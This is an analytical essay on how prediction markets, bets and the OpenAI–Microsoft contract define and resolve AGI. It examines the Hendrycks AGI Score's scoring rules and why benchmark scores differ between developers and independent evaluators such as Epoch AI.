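A writer can avoid technical disputes about what AGI is by asking only whether somebody announces that it has arrived. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* would have resolved YES if the company or "an official representative" had announced this by the end of the year. About 1,000 people traded a total of $358,000 on it.

A market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI needs a rule for what counts as an announcement. Polymarket treats official information from OpenAI as its primary source but also accepts "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives the 2026 version of this market a C because the rule has several sources and no tie-break between them. Suppose an executive says in an interview, "We have basically built AGI," newspapers report this as an announcement,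 and the company's press office denies it. Both sides could then cite the rule. Kalshi's rule is narrower and requires the outcome to be "verified from OpenAI", according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* That excludes newspaper reports, but a judge would still have to decide whether the executive or the press office spoke for the company.

OpenAI has complete control over the outcome of these markets. Rigging a leaderboard takes many votes or a specially tuned model, but OpenAI can settle these markets with one sentence, which its employees may know about days in advance. The company could also announce AGI for publicity, or avoid the word for legal reasons, so the price reflects what traders expect OpenAI to say.

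The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs forecasting questions on public policy, wrote a much more thorough rule of this kind for governments. Its question *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) covered declarations up to 31 July 2026. A head of government, minister, agency or official spokesperson had to use the term "AGI" or "Artificial General Intelligence" and claim the achievement for their own country. A declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI could therefore count if it came from an American official, but not if it came from a French one.

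The rule excludes plans, funding announcements and statements made in a personal capacity. A government's declaration of "superintelligence" would not have counted either unless it also used the required word, even though superintelligence is a stronger claim than AGI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative told forecasters that agreement among experts was irrelevant and that they should consider the political incentives for declaring AGI.

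Even this rule needs a judge, because the statement had to be "a formal announcement or major claim of achievement", and "casual, off-hand, or speculative references" did not qualify. That distinction would be hard to apply if a president departed from a prepared speech to say that the country now has AGI.

### Arbiters in reserve

On 15 and 16 August 2026, five people agreed on X to bet on whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (MacAskill, Albanie and colleagues, 2026), official statistics settle almost everything, and an arbiter decides only as a last resort. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%.

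Let y be real US GDP per person in a given quarter, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes it. The fast-growth side wins if, in some quarter Q up to the end of 2033,

y(Q) ≥ 1.15 × the highest y in any quarter up to Q − 4

The comparison with an earlier peak prevents a recovery from counting as explosive growth. Suppose output per person falls from $70,000 to $60,000 in a recession and reaches $70,500 a year later. Growth over the year is 17.5%, but output is less than 1% above the old peak, so the bet continues. Moll posted this clause on the second day of negotiations. MacAskill posted another that counts only human beings as population, in case statisticians ever include AI systems.

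Official figures change as more data arrive, so if a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Outside this range, the first qualifying figure settles the bet, even if it is later revised. AI questions could use a similar rule. If the threshold is 95%, a model's score of 95.4% could require a second evaluation, while a score of 99% would settle the question at once.

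Despite the title of the document, the bet resolves on growth from any cause, unlike AdamK's answer about growth "attributed primarily to AI".

The weak point is that MacAskill and colleagues have yet to choose an arbiter. A neutral third party will decide if the parties disagree about the result or if BEA abandons the series, but by the time one is needed, each side will know which candidates are likely to favour it. Nobody has put money into escrow either, so a loser who disliked the arbiter could refuse to pay, with some damage to their reputation. Choosing an arbiter and a substitute in advance would have taken little effort.

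For its most important questions, Metaculus names the arbiter in advance. It calls this person or group a Resolution Council, and may appoint a replacement if a member is unavailable. This is useful for long-running questions, because a market's author may have left by the time it resolves.

The largest sums that have depended on a definition of AGI were at stake in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, not in a prediction market. Under the agreement, some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause back to 2019, when OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which is hard to use in a contract. The companies later adopted a financial measure. According to documents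 The Information reported on in 2024, AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits to which early investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that "an independent expert panel" verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI had a financial interest in an early declaration and Microsoft in a late one, so neither could be trusted to decide alone. But the panel could only review a declaration that OpenAI chose to make, and OpenAI (2025) did not say who would appoint the experts or what standard they would apply.

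The panel seems to have lost its purpose within six months. Under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032. OpenAI did not mention the panel. Willison and The Verge both infer that the AGI clause is dead. They are probably right, since a fixed date now governs the payments that used to depend on the panel. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies tried a definition, then a profit figure and then a panel before settling on a fixed date. The change also leaves one of AdamK's answers, on whether OpenAI will announce AGI in the sense that matters for this agreement, without an obvious way to resolve YES.

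The table compares the arrangements by who settles the question, with AdamK's in the last row.

| Who settles it | Discretion | Conflict of interest | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | Very little on a normal day | Developers can tune models to please voters | Wait for the page, then an unnamed substitute; in some markets NO, in others a staff decision |
| Platform staff | Wide, including replacing a source | Small, since staff cannot enter competitions | Void the question |
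| Any credible paper or leaderboard | Moderate: what is "official" or "widely-cited"? | Scores may come from the developer | "Not Applicable" after the deadline |
| Developer's announcement | Little, unless the statement is equivocal | Severe, since the developer controls the outcome | Press reports, or nothing |
| Government's declaration | Some: was the remark formal? | Governments may want the prestige | None in the rule |
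| Official statistics | Almost none | Low for the statisticians | An arbiter whom the parties have yet to choose |
| Expert panel | Very wide, with no published standard | One party decides when to ask the panel | A fixed date for some of the rights |
| Market's creator | Wide | The creator may also trade | Moderators, if the resolution is indefensible |

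## How GPT-4 and GPT-5 were scored, and what a commensurate score would need

AdamK accepts a third party's score only if it is commensurate with the original evaluations of GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a judge has to know what those evaluations involved. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their tests in more than thirty pages of appendices. One pass mark is set in milliseconds, but many parts of the tests have only a few sample questions and leave the marking to the evaluator's judgment.

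### Ten abilities of ten points

The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies almost all the major IQ tests. Psychologists built it by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each broad ability into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it to AI and left out physical skills such as movement and touch.

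"A Definition of AGI" gives each ability ten points. In people, performance on reasoning puzzles is a good predictor of performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more weight. The paper expresses doubt that this holds for AI systems, so it uses equal weights, though it accepts that other weights could be reasonable. Modest changes to the weights would have little effect on the scores. For example, moving five of the ten points for speed to reasoning would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 59%.

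| Ability | Parts and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
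| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 |
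| Speed | Ten tests of 1 point, from reading to moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 improved most on reasoning, where GPT-4 had scored zero, but did not improve on speed or on either kind of long-term memory. Memory storage and speed account for 17 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacks.

"A Definition of AGI" warns that the total score can mislead and recommends publishing the whole profile. It says a model that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. AdamK's rule uses only the total, but its high threshold limits how large such gaps can be.

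### How a model earns a point

For about half of the 100 points, the appendices give a test and a pass mark. These are some of them:

| Part | Points | Test and pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 2 | Over 85% on PIQA, about everyday physics, and over 80% on a test of everyday morality |
| Arithmetic | 2 | Over 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems |
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, the human level |
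| Theory of mind | 2 | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench, also human levels |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test |
| Avoiding hallucinations | 4 | Under 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | Over 80% on each of five tests, one of which is reading clocks |
| Speech recognition | 4 | Under 5.83% of words wrong on clean recordings, and under 12.69% on harder ones |

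Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit, determine the scores for science, social science and history. A subject counts only if the model gets the top mark, which roughly the best fifth of candidates get. In each area, one such subject earns one point and two or more earn two, so a model could get full marks for history without knowing any American history.

Commonsense has no partial credit, but mathematics and perception do. In mathematics, a model gets one point for rudimentary skill, such as school-level algebra, and the second for competition-level problems. Perception covers five tasks, including captioning images and spotting physically impossible events in videos. A model gets two points for doing one of them well and four for doing all five well, so a model that fails a single task apparently gets only two.

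Induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, is tested with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which one must complete a pattern of shapes. A model earns no points if it ranks in the lower half of a human population, one point for the 50th to 90th percentile, and two for the top tenth. It is tested once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions, so four points are available.

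An evaluator has to test many of the remaining parts by hand. For culture, the evaluator plays the opening of "White Christmas" and asks which word comes next. For visual working memory, they show the model a film up to three hours long and ask questions about the plot, including some that the film doesn't answer. For fluency, they give the model a minute to list uses for a pencil and compare the list with what a typical well-educated adult would produce.

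The tests of memory storage take the most work to run. For example, the evaluator tells the model a phone number, gives it "48 hours' worth of experiences", and then asks for the number in a new session. The paper doesn't define what that phrase means for a model, which can read a novel in seconds.

GPT-5 was run in "Auto" mode, where the software chooses how long the model thinks before it answers. Longer thinking probably helps with reasoning but counts against the model in the speed tests. An evaluator could get a higher total by using a slow setting for reasoning and a fast one for speed. The appendices have no rule against this, but it would be hard to call the result commensurate with a single run in Auto mode.

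The rules on tools are also incomplete. Search and other tools are disabled for commonsense, arithmetic, hallucinations and all of memory storage, and search is enabled for current affairs. An evaluator who gave the model a calculator would break the rules for arithmetic, but not clearly those for algebra or calculus.

### What the authors leave to the evaluator

Because Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by tasks, they usually regard passing a dataset as "necessary but not sufficient". A model may pass because its developer trained it on nearly identical questions, so they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or find similar new ones. But in the appendices they call many of the tests sufficient, "subject to memorization and robustness checks". The appendices give no limit on how far a score may drop when questions are reworded, so a model that passes GSM8K with 96% but gets 88% on a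 reworded version might still fail the checks.

Evaluators may also use the best tests available at the time, which should help the definition last. Barnett's question on Metaculus depends on two benchmarks that developers have largely stopped reporting. Under this definition, someone scoring a model in 2032 can replace any test that has leaked or become too easy. But each replacement makes it harder to compare the new score with the old ones.

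For example, the paper gives a single point for adaptation and describes its card-sorting test as related to ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark that requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Newer models have since replaced both. A model with scores like these might still sort cards with fewer than 15 errors, so whether it earns the point could depend entirely on which test the evaluator considered the best of its day.

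An outside evaluator cannot repeat the original tests exactly. They included two private sets of Raven's puzzles, which keeps the answers out of training data but also prevents other evaluators from using them. The paper reports the points for each part, but not GPT-5's accuracy on the named datasets. An evaluator who gets a different result on deduction therefore can't check whether GPT-5 originally passed with 87% or 97%.

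Evaluators will probably disagree most about memory storage. Some chatbots save notes about a user and look them up in later conversations. "A Definition of AGI" forbids external tools in these tests and describes retrieval from a database as a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a missing ability. It suggests that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. One evaluator could treat the saved notes as an external tool and award no points, while another could treat them as part of the product that customers use and award most of the ten points. That decision alone could settle AdamK's market.

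Scoring hallucinations raises a similar problem because the appendix does not explain how to calculate the rate. SimpleQA classes each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model attempts 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong, its hallucination rate is 3% of all questions, which earns four points, or 7.5% of attempted questions, which earns none.

Khoja, one of the authors, has also used a different standard. In their December 2025 forecasts, Ren and Khoja would count hallucinations as fixed if models could reliably cite internet sources. They consider it inappropriate to test models without outside information if people don't normally use them that way. Their question concerned everyday use, so this doesn't contradict the AGI Score, but an evaluator in 2028 could find the score's ban on search outdated for the same reason.

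The authors expect evaluators to disagree, writing that "different people could issue their own estimates of the AGI score" and that readers can decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. This is sensible for a research paper, because a reader who sees estimates of 93% and 97% learns that the model is close to the standard. But AdamK has to decide which side of 95% the score falls on, and the paper gives no method for choosing between two reasonable graders.

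### From 58% to 57%

AdamK gives GPT-5's score as 58% in both *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* and *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*. That was the published figure in October 2025, but the current text has 57%.

The difference comes from working memory. In the October 2025 text, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 five points for it in their summary table but four in their detailed table, with two for text, none for sound, one for vision and one for combinations. The third and current version gives four in both tables. None of the part scores that appear in both versions changed, so Hendrycks and colleagues almost certainly corrected a mistake in the summary rather than retested GPT-5.

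The one-point difference hardly matters at 58%, but a rule tied to "the original evaluations" has to specify which score is the original. Suppose AdamK had required a third party to rescore GPT-5 and come within three points of the published result. A score of 54% would qualify against the current figure of 57% but not against the 58% in the market's text, while a score of 61% would qualify only against the 58%. It would be better to compare the points awarded for each part, because those stayed the same and because two evaluators can reach 57% by awarding quite different points.

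The same mistake near the threshold would be serious. If a summary table showed 96% but the parts added up to 95%, AdamK might resolve the market to YES before anyone noticed. Manifold's moderators would then have to decide whether a resolution based on the paper's published total was defensible.

The paper's standard for general knowledge also changed, from facts familiar to "most members of society" in October 2025 to facts familiar to "most well-educated people" now. GPT-5's score in that category stayed at nine points. AdamK's rule doesn't specify a version of the paper, so a later evaluator could choose either wording.

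### Four points to spare

AdamK requires a score above 95%, and because the scheme awards only whole points, a model needs at least 96%. Suppose one evaluator gives a model 97%. A second evaluator agrees on everything except natural speech, and withholds the two points for it because the model's voice sounds slightly robotic. Hendrycks and colleagues name no test for natural speech, only sample sentences for the model to read aloud. The second evaluator's total is 95%, so the model doesn't qualify.

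About 50 of the 100 points have no named test with a numerical pass mark, including all ten for memory storage, all ten for speed and most of those for working memory. Suppose a model deserves 100%, but a strict evaluator withholds each of these 50 points with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The model then has about a 90% chance of scoring at least 96%. If the probability of withholding each point is 10%, that chance falls to 43%. This extra strictness alone would roughly halve P(YES | M) in the price formula.

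Real disagreements would not be independent. An evaluator who is strict about one memory test will probably be strict about the others, and some points are awarded in blocks. Four points, the whole margin, depend on the pass mark for hallucinations, so a model that narrowly failed SimpleQA would need full marks on everything else, including drawing circles with a mouse and telling which of two chords is more dissonant.

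Ren and Khoja give an 80% chance that some AI system will earn at least eight of the ten points for memory storage by the end of 2028. Khoja gives a much lower chance, 50%, that a model will score above 95% overall by the same date. The gap isn't surprising, because a system with exactly eight memory points could miss only two more points elsewhere and still score above 95%.

### Adding up the same points differently

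Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the use of an ordinary average, because it lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Reasoning depends on working memory, for example, so a model with very little working memory may not be able to use its other abilities fully. The proposed alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

AGI(p) = (average of sᵖ over the ten abilities)^(1/p)

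Here s is a model's score on one ability, as a percentage of the available points. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more. For two abilities with scores of 100% and 25%, the result is 62.5% at p = 1, 50% at p = 0 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean) and 40% at p = −1. Fourati then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. For the October 2025 profiles, this gives:

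| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Averaged over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The objection to the ordinary average is reasonable, and "A Definition of AGI", which introduced the AGI Score, makes much the same point about amnesia. But GPT-5's 24% depends heavily on how zeros are handled. When p is zero or negative, a single score of zero would make the whole result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with 1% instead would give GPT-5 about 36%.

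Fourati also simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it earns three of the ten points for memory storage. Its ordinary average rises from 58% to 61%, but its coherence score, calculated with the formula, rises from 24% to about 55%. It seems odd that a small improvement in one ability more than doubles a measure of general intelligence.

Fourati also supports the 24% by noting that it is closer than the 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests don't measure the same quantity. On an easier benchmark, the ordinary average would have been closer.

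The measure works better near AdamK's threshold, where no ability can have a score of zero. Suppose two models both have an AGI Score of 96%. If one is one point short on each of four abilities, its coherence score is 95.9%. If the other is four points short on one ability, its coherence score is just under 95%. A market using this measure and the same threshold would accept the first and reject the second. The total would still depend on the same contested points, so a better way of averaging would not make evaluators agree.

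### Who may certify a score or change the definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) argues that more evidence about AI systems won't settle whether AGI has arrived, because rival definitions measure different things. It proposes a governance framework for judging whether a definition is fit for use in public decisions. Users rate the definition on five criteria, then examine who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, who can check it from outside and who may revise it.

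Aguilera Briones tried the framework on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdict depended on the type of definition:

- Definitions based on task performance supported the claim.
- Psychometric definitions, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, did not. Neither did those based on levels of capability or on how efficiently a system learns new skills.
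- Economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers.
- A sixth position, that AGI is not a useful yes-or-no category, gave no verdict.

The claim uses the psychometric approach's phrase "well-educated adult" without its demanding tests. A headline that a model "beats educated adults" would therefore be poor evidence for resolving AdamK's market. The exercise is also limited because Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, rated them and drew the conclusions, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Nobody else has yet shown that two people applying the framework would reach the same ratings.

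The questions about authority are still useful for a resolution rule. AdamK's text covers certification vaguely, but it doesn't assign anyone to check the certified score or specify what happens if the definition changes. The paper has already been revised, and it accepts other weights as reasonable. If a later version gave memory storage 15 points and speed 5, a model could score above 95% under one version and below it under the other.

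The market pages also contain no information on whether AdamK has any connection with the paper. A connection would be worth disclosing, because an author who ran the market could publish a score and then decide whether it counts.

In August 2026 the project's website, maintained by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although companies had released several generations of models since. No one else appears to have published a full AGI Score for a later model. If a third party announces one, AdamK will have no precedent for deciding whether the scoring is commensurate.

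## How far scores for the same model differ between evaluators

There is no second AGI Score to compare, so the evidence on how well evaluators agree comes from other tests. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and outside groups often run the same benchmarks. Some of these pairs of scores differ by about a point, while others differ by ten or more, usually because the evaluators used different settings, meaning everything besides the model that affects a score.

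### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original, very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that other models solved less than 2% of the problems, while a new model, o3, could solve over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let it use a lot of computation on each problem. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it within days and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. A market on whether o3 would reach 20% could have resolved either way, depending on whose score its rules accepted.

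Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, allowed more computation, or tested a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290). If the larger set contains the smaller one, the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. The released o3 solved 10% of the 290 problems, or 29, and even if all 29 were among the original 180, its score on those would be only 16%.

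The model had also changed. OpenAI said it had tuned the released version for speed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, tested both versions. On held-back tasks from the first ARC-AGI, the December version scored 75.7% with six attempts per task, within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs. It scored 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computation. The released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting.

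OpenAI's own December results included a lower figure close to the one Epoch AI later found, but the 25% got the attention. This matters for resolution rules because a score and a release date can belong to different versions of a model with the same name. AdamK's rule does not require the evaluator to test the version customers can use.

The gap was similar for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32%, while Epoch AI ranked o3-mini below o4-mini, which scored between 15% and 19%, according to Crouse in *OpenAI’s o3*. The blog post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods. A judge in the same position could not work out which setting caused the difference between the two scores.

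### Later comparisons

The independent scores below come from Epoch AI's runs, except the Humanity's Last Exam score, which Epoch AI lists on its page for the model.

| Model | Benchmark | Company's score | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPQA Diamond | 65% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPQA Diamond | 69.8% | 67.0% |
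| GPT-5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 30.7% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.0% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 77% |

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is the most reassuring case. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own for the best models of eight developers and found no significant difference for any of them. The comparison could have detected only large differences, because Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of two to three points. Six of the seven scores that developers had reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged about one point higher. A one-point difference matters little unless a score is close to a market's threshold, but those are the cases in which people dispute the resolution.

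An older example is the ten-point gap between evaluators' scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same test. Epoch AI averaged 16 runs to get its score of 55%. It attributed the gap to settings and added that evaluators often don't publish their prompts. Prompts now seem to matter less on simple tests. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, an open OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and degrees of randomness, which is within the range that chance would produce.

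Access to tools affects scores more. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Pro scored 42% on Humanity's Last Exam when it could search the web and run code, 11 points more than without tools. One of AdamK's markets has an answer that requires a score above 45% "without tools" on this exam, so a judge would have to reject a score of 50% from a model that used a search engine. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* gives the best score so far on the exam as 55%, but doesn't state whether the model that achieved it had tools.

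Search can also change what a test measures. FrontierMath allows it, since mathematicians look up papers too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

### The software around the model

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from Python projects. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. The model works through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Epoch AI considers the choice of scaffold the largest single influence on such scores.

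The six-point gap for GPT-5.2 in the table is therefore unsurprising. The 80.0% is OpenAI's figure, as Theory Delta reports it, and the 74% is from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are within a point of each other on the companies' own scores, but Opus 4.5 is three points ahead on Epoch AI's. The same evaluator's score for a model can also change. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computing environment and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested did significantly better, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

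Evaluators don't always run the whole test. Epoch AI omits 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI omitted 23 when it tested GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the remaining 477. Counting the missing tasks as failures, the worst case, would have lowered its score to 71.5%. For GPT-5 Mini, leaving out Epoch AI's 16 tasks changes the score by only a tenth of a percentage point. Still, a rule with a threshold near the reported score should state how to count omitted tasks.

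Technical failures can count as wrong answers. Epoch AI had trouble reaching Gemini 3 Pro's servers soon after its release, and after at least ten retries it marked three of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier incorrect. The model scored 19%, and would have scored 25% if it had solved all three. Anthropic describes a similar problem with coding tests, where a brief spike in memory use can shut down a task the model would otherwise have completed.

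Models that anyone can download are also hard to score consistently, because many companies host them. One host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the instruction that sets how long OpenAI's open model should think, so the low, medium and high settings all performed alike. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its own model's score on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 points depending on which programming interface the evaluator used. Epoch AI found that hosts serve new models noticeably worse than established ones, and announcement windows give evaluators a reason to test in the first weeks after a model's release.

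One remedy is to test every model with the same scaffold. SWE-bench's maintainers did this in February 2026, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed results that the laboratories had not reported themselves. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, did the same on a harder successor with 731 public tasks, using a scaffold that gives the model only a command line. A shared scaffold makes models easier to compare, but it can understate what a model does in the product that customers use. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products to measure the limits of what AI can do. Milestone questions seem closer to the second purpose, though few question writers specify which they mean.

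The difference can be very large. In October 2026 Morph, a company that sells coding tools, listed three figures that could each pass for the best score on SWE-bench Pro:

- 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, from a list of scores that developers had reported
- 61.5% for Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, on the public tasks with a standard setup
- 51.5% for Muse Spark 1.1 on private tasks that the benchmark's owner holds back

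The top two figures are for different models, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. But a market on whether any model would reach 75% could resolve YES using the developers' list and NO using the standard one. The ten-point gap between Muse Spark's two scores may reflect leaked public tasks, harder private tasks, or both.

ARC Prize avoids much of this variation by treating only one setup as official. When GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize ran the model again in a special mode to study its mistakes. The official score excludes that run and comes from the standard software and held-back tasks.

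### More than one attempt

A rule that doesn't limit attempts makes a threshold easier to reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, one through the ChatGPT website and one through Epoch AI's usual scaffold. The model solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each run, but not the same six. Across both runs, it solved eight problems (17%) at least once.

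Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on FrontierMath Tier 4, and the model solved 38% of the problems at least once. The more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro scored the same 38% in a single run. A table that labelled both figures "FrontierMath Tier 4" would show the models as tied and leave out the difference in the number of attempts.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

Some benchmark graders reject correct answers. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not consistently solve, and at least 59.4% had serious flaws, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In one task, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

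About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model that relied only on the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%. Epoch AI's best score is 83%. Theory Delta, a fairly weak source, reports 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A score that high could mean that the model is very good at guessing what the tests require, or that it saw the original fixes in training.

OpenAI found direct evidence that models had already seen some of the benchmark's tasks or their fixes. An automated tester questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did this given only a task's ID number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling the project's release notes. OpenAI has stopped publishing scores on the benchmark,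 so a market question that depends on OpenAI's score might never get one.

Automated tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four project maintainers reviewed changes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. Their review covered only three of the 12 projects and 19% of the tasks. Still, a model could reach the milestone "AI fixes 80% of real bugs" when judged by automated tests but not when judged by maintainers.

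FrontierMath had more errors than SWE-bench. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose sharply on the hardest tier:

| Model | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 35% | about 73% |

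The 17% for GPT-5.2 is from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Both figures for GPT-5.5 are from a consultancy's blog post, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), though The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives a similar 75% for the corrected version. Some of the increase may come from different runs or settings. Dropping seven problems also raised the scores, but only slightly. If GPT-5.2 had solved none of the dropped problems, its score would have risen from eight out of 48 to eight out of 41, or 20%. Most of its rise must have another cause, and the obvious one is errors in the old answer key that made correct answers count as wrong.

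The rankings stayed similar, so the old version was still useful for comparing models. It was much less useful for judging whether a model had reached a particular score. The outcome of a market on whether any model would reach 60% on the hardest tier depended partly on when Epoch AI found its mistakes. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, pooled more than 120 runs to estimate the share of problems that models could solve at all. Some problems were probably out of reach because the stated answer was wrong. Newer models are much better, and the best score on the corrected hardest tier is now 100%.

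OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's original hardest tier, with solutions, which raises the question of whether its models benefit from having seen the answers. Epoch AI holds back the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI has and 50% of those it doesn't. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, respectively. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems to which OpenAI has solutions and 42% of the others, but neither of its differences is statistically significant. If leaked answers had helped, the models would have done better on the hardest-tier problems OpenAI has, so these figures give little reason to suspect cheating.

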